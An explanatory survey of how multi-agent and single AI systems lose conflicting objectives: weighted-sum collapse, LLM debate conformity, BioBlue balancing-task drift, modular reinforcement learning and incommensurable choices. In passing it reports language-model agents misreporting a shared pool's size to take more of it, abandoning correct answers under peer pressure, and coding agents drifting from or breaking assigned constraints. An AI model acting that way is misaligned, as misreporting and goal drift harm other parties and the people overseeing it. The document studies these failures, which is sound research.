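# Keeping conflicting objectives unresolved in multi-agent AI systems: the methods, and whether they make systems more or less stable

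## Conflicting objectives, collapse and stability

A multi-agent system is a group of agents in a shared environment, where each agent's results depend partly on what the others do. The agents may be robots, trading programs or large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) that can place orders or send messages. An objective is something an agent or person is trying to achieve, such as profit, safety or a share of a resource. Objectives conflict when no available choice fully serves all of them. A designer can merge conflicting objectives into a single target before the system starts, or keep them separate so that people can see them and change the balance between them later.

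A principal is a person or organization that an agent acts for. A stakeholder is anyone affected by the system's decisions, whether or not the system acts for them. If a program sets a shop's prices, the shop's owner is its principal and the customers are stakeholders.

### Where the conflict sits

The most obvious conflicts are between agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a retailer with two agents, one responsible for keeping products in stock and the other for limiting the cash tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent orders a three-month buffer, and the cash agent delays the orders. Both keep meeting their own targets while the company's profit falls. The agents have the same principal, so the conflict comes entirely from how the company divided the work.

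A single agent can also have conflicting objectives. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) describes a commuter who wants to spend little money and little time. A taxi costs 20 and takes 10, while a train costs 5 and takes 30, so no option is both cheapest and quickest.

The conflict can also be between the people the agents serve. In another example from Rădulescu and colleagues, a group of friends lets a group of agents, one per friend, choose their joint holiday. The friends will all get the same hotel, hours of sun and nearby museums, but they value these things differently.

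So the number of agents is a poor guide to the amount of conflict. If all the members of a team serve one interest, a designer can treat the team as one big agent that picks everybody's actions, as Rădulescu and colleagues note, though the computation gets much harder as the team grows. The friends offer no such shortcut until somebody decides how much each friend's wishes should count. Nor does it help to make every agent more faithful to its own principal. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, stress that aligning agents with different actors cannot prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge. (They use "conflict" for a bad result, an outcome that leaves possible mutual gains untaken. The everyday sense, a difference of aims whatever comes of it, is the more useful one here.)

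Some conflicts are also less permanent than they look. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) separates strict trade-offs, where more of one value always means less of another, from contingent ones that current technology or institutions create. When Google DeepMind worked with the Royal Free Hospital to diagnose acute kidney injury earlier, that goal conflicted with the privacy of patient data. Better methods might ease such a conflict, and people are more likely to look for them if the conflict is visible than if a formula has already resolved it at the expense of privacy.

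### Merging objectives into one number

A choice is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. The same test works for objectives, such as time and price, in place of people. Two commuters who share a taxi pay 10 each, which is half the price of riding alone, and the trip takes the same time, so sharing is better for both. The test doesn't rank the shared taxi against the train, because one is quicker and the other is cheaper. Pareto-optimality rules out wasteful choices but usually leaves several others to choose from.

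Scalarisation picks among them by combining the objectives into one number to maximise. The common form is a weighted sum, which multiplies each objective's score by a weight and adds the results. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls it the dominant practical workaround in training language models on several rewards at once, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and format.

A small example shows what can go wrong. A system has ten units of some resource, say staff hours, to split between objectives A and B. Call the shares a and b, so that a + b = 10. The designer cares about the two almost equally and chooses weights of 0.51 and 0.49. The system then maximises

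0.51a + 0.49b.

Substituting 10 − a for b in 0.51a + 0.49b gives 4.9 + 0.02a, which increases with a, so the best split gives all ten units to A. If the weights are reversed, the best split gives all ten to B. If both weights are exactly 0.5, every split scores the same.

Now keep the original weights and maximise

0.51 ln(1 + a) + 0.49 ln(1 + b).

The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so an objective's fifth unit adds less than its first. This is called concave aggregation, and it rewards balance. At the best split, a little more resource adds the same amount to the total score for either objective, so 0.51/(1 + a) = 0.49/(1 + b). With ten units in total, a is about 5.1 and b is about 4.9. Reversing the weights now shifts about a quarter of a unit from one objective to the other.

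The designer's intention was the same both times, and so were the weights. The shape of the aggregation decided whether B survived.

However, concave aggregation does not guarantee that every objective gets a share. With ln(1 + b), B still gets nothing once its weight falls to one-twelfth or less, because the first small amount given to B is then worth no more than the last small amount given to A. Without the added 1, any objective with a positive weight gets a share, because the logarithm of a share falls without limit as the share approaches zero.

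Whether a weighted sum selects a compromise also depends on the shape of the set of options. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (Frommann, 2026) tested 99 weightings on two sets of designs, scoring each design on two costs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). In one set, the evenly balanced design costs about 0.37 on each criterion, and a weighted sum can select compromises. In the other, it costs about 0.56 on each, and the weighted sum selects extreme designs. With equal weights, for example, an extreme design that costs 0 on one criterion and 1 on the other averages 0.5, which is worse than 0.37 but better than 0.56. The ten units fall exactly on the boundary between these two cases, so a difference of 0.02 in the weights could determine the entire outcome.

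Frommann also tested a weighted geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. It could reach compromises in both sets. A score of zero on either criterion makes the whole product zero, so the method tends to avoid the extremes, though Frommann attributes this partly to the scoring curves used in the test.

An objective that the designer leaves out fares worse than B. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled an agent with limited resources whose target covers only some of the things its principal cares about. They proved that if the optimisation converges, everything missing from the target ends at its lowest possible level, because as long as some of a neglected good remains, the agent can give up a little of it to get more of something the target includes. In their example, the designers of a content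 recommender care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but include only the first two in the target. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. In the same model, a principal who can revise the target at intervals does gain from the agent's work.

Real training runs produce milder versions of this. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's record of training failures, describes a run in which a weighted sum of rewards improved the easy components while correctness fell. The remedy was to gate the reward on correctness, so that a wrong answer could no longer compensate by scoring well on the other components.

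Frommann argues for merging objectives because someone with a list of good compromises still needs a rule for picking which design goes into production. Rădulescu and colleagues agree, but question whether the choice has to be settled in advance. A seriously ill patient can rarely say beforehand how much extra risk of side effects they would accept for a better chance of a cure. For such cases, Rădulescu and colleagues recommend computing a set of options that contains a best choice for every preference the patient might plausibly have, and letting the patient pick.

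In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) go further and argue for keeping measures that contradict each other. Three common definitions of a fair prediction cannot all hold at once unless the predictor is perfect or the groups have identical base rates. Dropping one definition restores consistency, but it also leaves out the people whose idea of fairness that definition expressed. This argument seems right. Their other claim, that training on conflicting measures makes models more robust, has less support for multi-agent systems. One of the results they cite comes from a vision task that combined labelling a scene with estimating depth, which is very different from several parties with different interests.

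### Three kinds of collapse

Collapse means losing a conflict that someone meant to keep. For example, the weighted sum that gives A all ten units collapses the conflicting objectives into one.

Groups of language models are prone to collapse into one opinion. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) let models exchange messages over several rounds and scored the opinion in each message. The models typically reached consensus, with disagreement shrinking by a roughly constant proportion each round. The final opinion depended strongly on the topic and the models' own biases, and hardly at all on their starting opinions, so it is hard to see the consensus as a weighing of the views that went into it.

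Convergence is often good, such as when two agents have different answers to the same sum. It becomes a problem when it comes from conformity, which means changing an answer because others hold a different one, not because of their reasons. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identifies premature consensus in 1,913 records of agents at work. In 1,053 of them, the agents agreed because others agreed, or treated the agreement itself as evidence.

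Persistent disagreement is a difference of aims or beliefs that remains after the parties have exchanged what they know. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) argues that in tasks that depend on values, such as content moderation, this disagreement may be a stable property of the case, and that designers are wrong to suppress it by default. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) tracks the entropy of the agents' positions after each round to detect the loss of disagreement. Entropy is high when positions are spread out and falls to zero when all agents hold the same one.

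In the last kind of collapse, one party comes to dominate. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four language-model agents draw on a shared pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Whatever they left in the pool doubled, up to the original $120, but if they left less than $12, the pool was gone. When the agents had equal power, five of the six models in the main comparison preserved the pool in every run. Borah then let one agent move last, after seeing what the others had taken. Survival rates fell on average by 53% when this "boss" had the same limit per round as everyone else, by 77% when a "king" could take all that remained, and by 87% when the king could also misreport the size of the pool.

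Individual models differed widely from the averages. OpenAI's GPT-5 sustained the pool in all five runs with a boss and in none with a king, while the older GPT-4o sustained it in all five runs of both kinds. Borah wrote the dominance into the rules, so the experiment is evidence about how a dominant party affects a shared resource, but not about how one agent comes to dominate others that started as its equals.

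### Three senses of stability

In *Metapreferences and the Reasons for Stability in Social Choice*, Grofman and Uhlaner (1985) found six meanings of "stability" in the study of voting alone, and thought scholars were partly talking past each other as a result. Two of the six meanings apply well to AI.

A system has outcome stability when it reaches a decision and does not overturn it. Agents that give the same answer at the end of a round may still lack this stability. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes coincidental agreement, which may dissolve as the agents keep reasoning, from a solution that persists. The failure is common enough that *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* lists it separately from premature consensus, with 834 records of groups switching or splitting among answers from round to round.

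System stability means that the parties keep accepting the arrangement even when particular decisions change. Grofman and Uhlaner point out that it is logically distinct from outcome stability. Voters may accept a result but revolt against using the same rule again, or they may support the rule but protest that a particular use of it was unfair.

Engineers who build control systems often require only that behaviour be bounded, meaning that no quantity the system controls grows without limit. A heating system that swings between 18 and 22 degrees all winter meets this requirement, although the temperature never settles. Two trading programs that keep outbidding each other fail it because their bids rise without limit.

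An arrangement can have one of these kinds of stability and lack another. Learning programs in certain strictly competitive games stay within bounds yet keep returning close to where they began. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves this, and *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) explains it with tools from physics. In politics, *Pluralism and Social Choice* (Miller, 1983) observes that the patterns of preference that pluralist theorists credit with steadying democracies are essentially the ones that leave majority decisions unsettled. Collapse can also occur with perfect outcome stability. The formula that gives A all ten units will do so every time, but the people who care about B may not keep accepting it.

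### Four questions for every case

1. How does the system represent the conflict? It might use a weighted sum, a concave function, separate scores that people can inspect, or separate agents with different instructions.
2. Who can adjust it? Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's principal could revise the target as conditions changed. The peasants in Borah's game had no way to limit the king.
3. What happens to it over time? A balance that holds for ten decisions may be gone after a thousand, a risk that experiments with a single agent over a long run can test directly.
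4. Which sense of stability does it affect, and in which direction? A method that stops a group from reopening its decisions improves outcome stability, and may cost it the consent of whoever keeps losing.

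## A single AI agent balancing several objectives over a long run

An agent can lose one of its objectives even when no other agent outvotes or persuades it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models simple balancing tasks that lasted 100 steps. At each step, the model read a few numbers describing the current state, replied with how much to harvest or consume, and then saw its reward. In tasks with two objectives, it saw a separate reward for each, with no combined total.

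Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini went through four such environments ten times each. One was a potato field, where more potatoes grew back if the model left more in the ground, up to a limit. In another, the model had to keep one quantity in a simulated body near a target by eating, a task called homeostasis after the way bodies regulate their temperature. A harder version had two quantities, each with its own target. In the last, the model could harvest up to ten units per step and had to divide them between two objectives. Each objective's reward was a concave function of its running total, so balanced totals gave the highest reward.

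### Two targets, and a drift past one of them

In the two-quantity task, each quantity has a target of 100 and follows the same rule:

new level = old level + amount consumed + random change.

Each quantity also has its own penalty. The model loses reward when the level is above or below a band around the target. Food is unlimited, but the model can't consume a negative amount, so when a level is too high, it can only consume nothing and wait for random changes to bring the level down.

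In one run, GPT-4o mini begins almost perfectly. The levels of A and B both fall to 3 below target, and the model consumes 3 of each. Random changes then leave A 5 below target and B 4 above, and the model consumes 5 of A and none of B.

By step 37 the model has fallen into giving B two or three units at every step, even when B is already slightly above target. Random falls cancel the excess, so B is only 1 above target after step 41. Then the model gives B 4 units and a random rise adds 3 more, which puts B 8 above target. The correct amount is now zero, but over the next nine steps the model gives B 3, 4, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 6 and 8 units. B is 37 above target by step 51 and 210 above by step 91, and it finishes 227 above.

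The model regulates A competently throughout. When A drops to 6 below target near the end, the model promptly gives it 5 units and adds 3 for B in the same reply. So the model has not lost track of the task as a whole, even though it is overfeeding B.

Another GPT-4o mini run went much further. The amount given to B rose by five units per step, with a few interruptions, until it reached 325, and B ended almost 11,000 above its target of 100. In one interruption, after giving B 75 and then 80 units, the model responded to A's low level by giving A 5 units and B none. It then resumed with 85 for B, as if continuing to count in fives.

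With a single quantity, both models mostly succeeded, and they were able to consume nothing when the level was high. In the two-quantity version, each quantity has its own unlimited supply and neither affects the other, so the objectives don't compete. The difficulty must therefore lie in attending to two things at once over many steps.

### Ten units to share

The last environment does have a trade-off, because each unit given to A is one that B cannot have. In one Claude 3.5 Haiku run, A started with 110 units and B with 120. After some small adjustments, the model split its ten units 5–5, then 6–4, 7–3 and 8–2. Favoring A was sensible while it was behind, and by step 7 the totals were 149 and 151. But the model then moved to 9–1 for three steps and to 10–0 at step 11, and in the published log it stayed at 10–0 to the end. A finished with 1,076 units and B with 154.

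The rewards did not justify this. If the value of another unit were inversely proportional to the total already collected for that objective, as with a logarithm, a unit for B would have been worth about seven times as much as a unit for A by the end.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose also ran a version in which they told the models outright that balancing the totals was beneficial. Performance improved, but some runs still collapsed. Given this hint, GPT-4o mini went from 5–5 to 4–6, 3–7, 2–8, 1–9 and 0–10 in six steps, this time favouring the objective that was already ahead. Claude 3.5 Haiku failed less severely. It alternated between 5–5 and 6–4 for most of a run, which closed the initial gap and then opened one of 88 units in the other direction.

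Writing the objectives down separately was therefore not enough to keep them separate in the agent's behavior. Nobody could intervene during a run either, so a drift that a supervisor might have noticed within ten steps could grow for another fifty or ninety.

### Why the models may have drifted

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes. Imitation fits the logs best: as a model's past actions pile up in the conversation, it may continue their pattern and pay less attention to its instructions. The steps of five and the slide from 5–5 to 0–10 look like this. If imitation is the cause, the drift should mostly disappear when the model can no longer see its earlier actions. That would be easy to test, because each turn already displays the current levels, so the model doesn't strictly need the history.

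Imitation doesn't explain why models had so little trouble with a single quantity, since they can copy their own earlier output in that case too. The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* gives imitation as its hypothesis but doesn't answer this question.

Another suggestion is that models fall back on maximising when they are unsure. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its actions, usually treats more reward as better without limit, and a model may have learned to do the same. If so, models should go to excess whenever they get into difficulty. In the potato field, however, GPT-4o mini harvested too little, letting the stock grow to its maximum and then taking only two, three or four potatoes at a time in a repeating cycle. The runaway levels in the two-quantity task are also weaker evidence for a maximising habit than they seem, because the models could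 add to a level but not subtract from it, so any runaway they caused had to be upward.

The last explanation that deserves much weight is training. If developers combine rewards for objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness in a weighted sum, models may learn that serving one objective fully is good enough. That would explain the 10–0 split, but it would also lead models to prefer extremes from the start, and the Claude run was balanced at first. It also explains little about the two-quantity task, where keeping both quantities on target is still the best result even if the two penalties are simply added. The proposed fix is to train models with concave rewards, and Three Laws, the research collective behind the experiments, published an agenda for doing so in December 2025.

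(Pihlakas and Kuriakose also raise the possibility that long repetition shifts a model's internal state, somewhat as boredom or fatigue might in a person. The two collapses in the shared-budget task were complete by steps 11 and 6, which seems early for fatigue.)

### How far the result carries

It is hard to know how common these failures were, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no aggregate scores and print only selected excerpts. They also labelled the failures by reading the logs, using categories that came partly from that reading. In an accompanying post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta write that models usually do not recover once they flip, but they give no recovery rate. They say they left out averages because failures begin at different steps, and because runs that collapse towards A cancel out runs that collapse towards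 B. These are good reasons not to plot an average run, but they don't justify leaving out how many of the ten runs failed.

Both models also date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. Three Laws' list of posts up to July 2026 includes no repeat on newer models, so the closest evidence about newer models comes from other tasks.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put models in charge of a fictional hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit, and found that most of the recent models kept to that goal under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over from a weaker agent whose record already showed drift, many of them continued it. This is close to what the imitation hypothesis predicts, although the record belonged to another agent and the fund had only one main goal.

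*OdysseyArena* (2026), a set of long interactive tasks, offers a similar hint. In 13 of 47 failed runs by Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the model kept repeating invalid actions after explicit feedback that they were wrong. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often this happens across all runs.

The objectives in BioBlue were labels without meaning, unlike those in real work, and a run could collapse towards either one. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave programming agents instructions that set one value against another, such as efficiency against security, and found that the agents were much more likely to break some constraints than others. Likely causes include the model's existing values, pressure from its environment and the context built up during the task. An agent given two meaningful objectives may therefore neglect the same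 one each time.

### A separate learner for each drive

The objectives in BioBlue had separate rewards, but one model chose both numbers in a single reply. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) separates the objectives further. Its simulated agent moves around a small grid and has four internal levels, comparable to food and water. Every level starts at 0.5, has a target of 5 and falls slightly with each step. The resource that raises each level is concentrated in a different part of the grid, so an agent that stays beside one resource lets the other three levels run down. Because the agent can only be in one place at a time, its objectives conflict, unlike those in BioBlue's two-quantity task.

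They compared two designs of equal size. The first has a single network, which learns from one combined reward. If d₁ to d₄ are the distances of the four levels from their targets, the agent's total need is

√(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴),

and its reward at each step is the amount by which that total falls. The modular design has four networks, one per level. Each sees everything the single network sees, but its reward depends only on its own level, whose need is d². To choose a move, every module scores the four directions by how much future reward it expects from each, and the agent takes the direction with the highest total score.

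So the modular agent does merge its objectives, but only at the moment of acting. They stay separate throughout learning.

The modular agent reached its targets sooner than the single network. Learning agents usually have to explore by making many random moves early on, or they settle for the first passable strategy they find. The single network did better the longer this random phase lasted, but the modular agent matched or beat the best single networks with almost no such phase. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that disagreement between the modules led the agent to explore, because when the water module determines the move, it takes the agent to parts of the grid that the food module would never have chosen, and the food module learns from what happens there.

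Halfway through the 30,000 steps, the experimenters fixed the fourth level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, while under the single network they drifted and did not clearly recover.

Dulberg and colleagues had expected modules to be more robust because each can learn to ignore changes that don't concern it. The reward formulas suggest another reason. When one level is stuck far from its target, the single network receives almost no reward for correcting the three levels it can still control. A level stuck at 20 is 15 away from its target, and 15⁴ is 50,625, which is far larger than the other terms under the square root. Suppose another level is one unit off target and the rest are fine. Before the disturbance, correcting it lowered the total need by 1. Afterwards, correcting it lowers the total from √50,626 to √50,625, or by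 about 0.002. The module responsible for that level still earns 1 for the same correction.

This is a good argument for keeping rewards separate, because an objective that can't be met then can't dominate the others. It also means the experiment compares two reward formulas as well as two designs. A single network trained on a plain sum of the four squared distances would not have had the same problem, and might have performed better.

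Adding up the modules' scores works here because all four levels have the same target and the same kind of reward. If one module's scores were a hundred times larger than the rest, that module would determine nearly every move. Dulberg and colleagues leave coordination as an open problem and suggest that another learner could adjust each module's weight as conditions change.

The modular approach could be tested on BioBlue's two-quantity task by giving each quantity its own copy of the model. This might well solve the problem, because both models could manage a single quantity and the two quantities are independent. The ten-unit task would still need a rule for dividing the units.

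### Options that no single score can rank

Such a rule normally assumes that the agent can compare any two options. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) argues that this assumption is false for some of the choices people care about most, and that agents built to optimise cannot detect when it fails.

Two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. The standard test is to improve one of them slightly. Suppose someone can't choose between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. If the two were equally good, a small discount on Lisbon would make it the better choice, so if the person still can't choose after the discount, the options weren't equally good.

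An agent that scores each option with a single number can't be torn in this way, because one number is always higher than, lower than or equal to another. An agent that lists the Pareto-optimal options keeps both cities on its list, but it also keeps both options when one is obviously the right choice. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option is better in every respect, so both stay on the list, and the list doesn't distinguish this easy choice from a hard one.

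Wang applies this to systems such as self-driving cars, which score possible paths by a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and other aims. In Wang's view, language models are different because they play the part of a decision-maker without having objectives of their own to weigh. That distinction is harder to maintain for an agent that places orders or, as in BioBlue, sets quantities for 100 steps and has to deal with the results.

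The proposed remedy is an ensemble of scoring models inside one agent, each with slightly different weights. The agent has a preference only if all the models agree, and otherwise treats the choice as hard. Wang presents this as a concept and does not test it, but a simple numerical example shows how it would behave.

Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for price and 4 for architecture, while Barcelona scores 4 for price and 8 for architecture. One model gives price a weight of 0.55 and architecture 0.45, so Lisbon wins by 6.2 to 5.8. Another swaps the weights, and Barcelona wins by the same margin. The agent reports a hard choice because the models disagree. If a discount raises Lisbon's price score to 8.5, the second model still ranks Barcelona first, by 6.2 to about 6.0, so the agent correctly continues to report a hard choice. At a price score of 9, both models rank Lisbon first.

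The ensemble does what Wang wants here, but the designer still has to choose the range of acceptable weights, and that range determines how many choices count as hard. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, a price score of 8.2 would be enough for Lisbon to win outright. Choosing a range is still easier to defend than choosing one exact weight.

Disagreement among the ensemble's models is also ambiguous. Wang rejects the entropy of a model's choices as a sign of hardness because it can't separate incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones. The ensemble handles equality, at least when the options are identical, but it handles uncertainty less well. If the designer learned the weights from data, the models might disagree only because there was too little data. Wang answers that the ensemble assumes no single correct set of weights exists, but this changes only how the disagreement is interpreted,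 not the output.

An agent that picks arbitrarily when a choice is hard can also end up worse off after several choices. Suppose it holds the discounted Lisbon trip, with its price score of 8.5, and somebody offers to exchange it for Barcelona. The choice is hard, so the agent may accept. If it is then offered Lisbon at the original price in exchange for Barcelona, that choice is hard too, and it may accept again. It would then have the same holiday it started with, at a worse price. An agent could avoid this by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything plainly worse, so an ensemble meant for long runs needs a memory as well as a unanimity rule.

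Arbitrary picks sometimes do less harm. In the ten-unit task, an agent that tossed a coin at every step to choose between 10–0 and 0–10 would usually add 400 to 600 units to each total over 100 steps. That is far more balanced than the Claude run that left B with 154.

Wang sees three ways to handle a choice once the agent has recognised it as hard: pass it to a person, pick arbitrarily, or let the agent revise its own objectives until it has a preference. People revise their objectives this way when they deliberate, but Wang knows of no technology that lets an agent do it with comparable autonomy, and doubts that it would be safe. Passing the choice to a person keeps the conflict open to adjustment, but it suits slower decisions better, since a car in traffic can't wait for an answer. For example, researchers simulated hundreds of policies for allocating liver transplants in the United States,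 discarded those that were worse on every count, and let policymakers choose among the rest. Once adopted, a policy ranks patients automatically, but people have chosen the trade-off and can revisit it.

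## Language models debating a question: how disagreement disappears

In a multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and reported better results on arithmetic and factual questions than with a single model. The agents share one objective, getting the answer right, so their disagreements are only about which answer is correct. When the correct answer is known, an experimenter can check whether the agents reached agreement by dropping wrong answers or correct ones. This check is not available when agents represent stakeholders with different objectives.

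### Groups that got worse by talking

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, used groups of three agents. Each agent first answers the question alone and gives its reasons. It then receives the question again, with its own previous answer and the other two agents' answers and reasons, and is prompted to update its answer. After a second round of updates, the answer that most agents give becomes the group's answer.

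The agents were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, listed from strongest to weakest. Ten combinations of these agents answered questions on common sense, academic subjects and school mathematics, with 100 questions of each type and five repetitions. To isolate the effect of debate, Wynn and colleagues compared the agents' majority vote after debate with the majority among their first answers.

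In the group of two Llamas and one Mistral, the stronger model was in the majority, and debate lowered accuracy by 8.0 points on common sense, 8.2 on academic subjects and 6.8 on mathematics. After debate, the group scored below a single Llama on all three. Groups with two copies of GPT-4o mini and one weaker model changed much less, by 2.2 points at most. Many of the differences are small enough to be chance, but all ten groups lost accuracy on common sense, which is harder to attribute to chance.

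Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues also told the agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer. This did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases there were more of them.

The comparison does not rule out that an agent may change its answer when asked a second time, even if no other agent has said anything.

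### Ten copies of one model, with two controls

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested this with teams of ten identical agents over three rounds. In the debate condition, each agent saw the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of the other nine. The final answer was the one with the most votes.

In one control, isolated self-correction, each agent got the same instruction to reconsider and its own previous answer, but nothing from its peers. Any difference between this and debate must come from what the peers wrote.

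The other control gave agents their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. The agents' prompts were long and crowded, as in a debate, but contained no opinions about the question they were answering. If debate does harm only by cluttering the prompt, agents in this control should do as badly as agents that debate.

The two tests were GSM-Hard, which has word problems with large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which has questions on difficult subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

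| Model and test | One agent, one answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

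Debate more than doubled Qwen's single-agent score on GSM-Hard, but in the controls, agents that reconsidered alone (self-correction) did at least as well. Self-correction scored higher than debate in all six rows, although both of Llama's gaps could be chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as self-correction.

On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents did better after reading about other problems than after reading about the one they were solving, so clutter doesn't explain Qwen's result. Bertalanič and Fortuna caution that the solutions to the other problems may have contained useful arithmetic methods.

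Ministral's fall to 20.7% is the most dramatic result but the weakest evidence. Agents had 350 tokens for each reply on GSM-Hard, and Ministral wrote longer replies after reading its peers' answers, so the limit cut off many of them before the final answer. Under the same limit on MMLU-Hard, 82% of its answers were unusable. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the MMLU-Hard limit to 1,024 tokens, debate trailed self-correction by only 3.3 points.

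Agreement grew even where accuracy fell. On MMLU-Hard, an average of 90.1% of Qwen agents held the same answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after self-correction. Some of the dissenting answers that disappeared were correct. At least one Qwen agent had the right answer on 70.3% of GSM-Hard problems after self-correction, compared with 64.5% after debate.

(Bertalanič and Fortuna put more weight on the "oracle gap", which is the difference between this figure and the team's score. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, however, the gap was 5.7 points with debate and about 9 without it. A large gap can simply mean that the dissenters are still there.)

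### Instability, conformity and persuasion

An agent that switches to the majority's answer may have conformed, found the argument convincing or been about to change anyway. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 hard multiple-choice questions and disagreed on about a thousand of them. For each agent on those questions, the researchers ran three separate second rounds from the same first answer. In one the agent reconsidered alone, in another it saw only its peers' answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

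This gave 5,200 cases, which they sorted as follows:

- **Instability:** the agent changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. This happened in 1,923 cases, or 37%.
- **Conformity:** the agent kept its answer when alone but switched to a peer's answer when it saw the answers without reasons. There were 960 such cases, which is 29% of those that were stable alone.
- **Persuasion:** the agent kept its answer in both of those conditions and switched to a peer's answer only when it could also read the reasoning. There were 487 such cases.

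In most of the remaining cases the agent never changed its answer.

When an agent reconsiders alone, its peers can't be the reason it changes its answer, and when it sees only their answers, their arguments can't be. However, each condition samples the model only once, and its answers can vary between calls. In a separate test on graduate-level science questions, repeated identical calls gave different answers in 22% of comparisons. Some of the agents counted as conforming would probably have changed their answers alone on another try, so the 29% figure is probably somewhat high.

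The word "persuasion" also needs some caution, and Hao and colleagues use the more neutral "reasoning-only peer adoption". In another experiment, they gave GPT-4o a wrong answer from a single peer, on questions where it had already proved easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the answer in 64% of cases when it came alone, 78% when the peer added text that looked like reasoning but did nothing to solve the problem, and 87% when the peer added a plausible wrong explanation. So GPT-4o was responding partly to the appearance of an argument.

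Conformity corrected more answers than it spoiled (349 against 295), while persuasion spoiled more than it corrected (166 against 146). If several copies of a capable model reach the same answer independently, their agreement is some evidence for the answer, and an agent that gives that agreement weight isn't making a mistake.

An agent is much less likely to answer correctly when few of its peers do. Hao and colleagues controlled how many of an agent's four peers were right. The agent's accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer and only 14.0% when one correct peer dissented from three wrong ones. It rose to 61.2% with two correct peers and 89.2% with three.

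Debate made the group no more accurate than self-reflection did. A majority vote was right 76.2% of the time on the agents' first answers, and 77.35% of the time both after they reconsidered alone and after full debate. Compared with self-reflection, debate corrected 107 group answers and made 107 others wrong, while using 57% more tokens.

An agent that gives in to its peers doesn't necessarily lose what it had worked out. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used statements that a model can complete only by way of an intermediate fact. To complete a statement about the country where the Sagrada Família stands, for instance, the model first has to identify Spain. Scripted peers then unanimously asserted a wrong answer. When the experimenters hid the agents' earlier answers, agents that gave in still represented the original intermediate fact internally in all four models tested. A unanimous transcript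 can therefore overstate how much the agents agree.

### Sampling many answers, or exchanging them

Taking a vote among several agents can improve accuracy even if the agents never communicate. If each agent picks the right one of two options 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five will be right about 68% of the time. Anyone who compares a debating group with a single agent will credit this gain to the debate.

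In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effects of voting and debate by testing groups of five agents on seven benchmarks. For Qwen2.5 7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, a vote on the first answers 76.9%, and the best of nine debate set-ups 73.8%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%.

They also gave a mathematical reason to expect no gain from the exchange. In their model, an agent's belief works like a tally. Suppose an agent has three marks for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.6. It then sees five answers from agents with the same belief and adds a mark for each. On average, three of the five will be right, which gives 6/10, still 0.6. If all five are right, the belief rises to 0.8, and if only one is right, it falls to 0.4. Mathematicians call this kind of process a martingale. Its value can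 move far from where it started, but its expected next value is always its current value.

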